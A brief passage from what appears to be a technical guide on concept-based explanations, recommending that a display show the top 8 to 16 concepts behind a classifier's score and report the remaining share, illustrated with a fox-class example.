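An extractor can therefore keep more concepts than it displays. For a single prediction, it is reasonable to show the 8 to 16 concepts that contribute most to the class score, after merging near-duplicates. The display should also give the total contribution of the rest. If the eight concepts shown contribute 5.1 to a fox score of 6 and 17 others contribute 0.9, the reader can see that the list leaves out 15% of the score.
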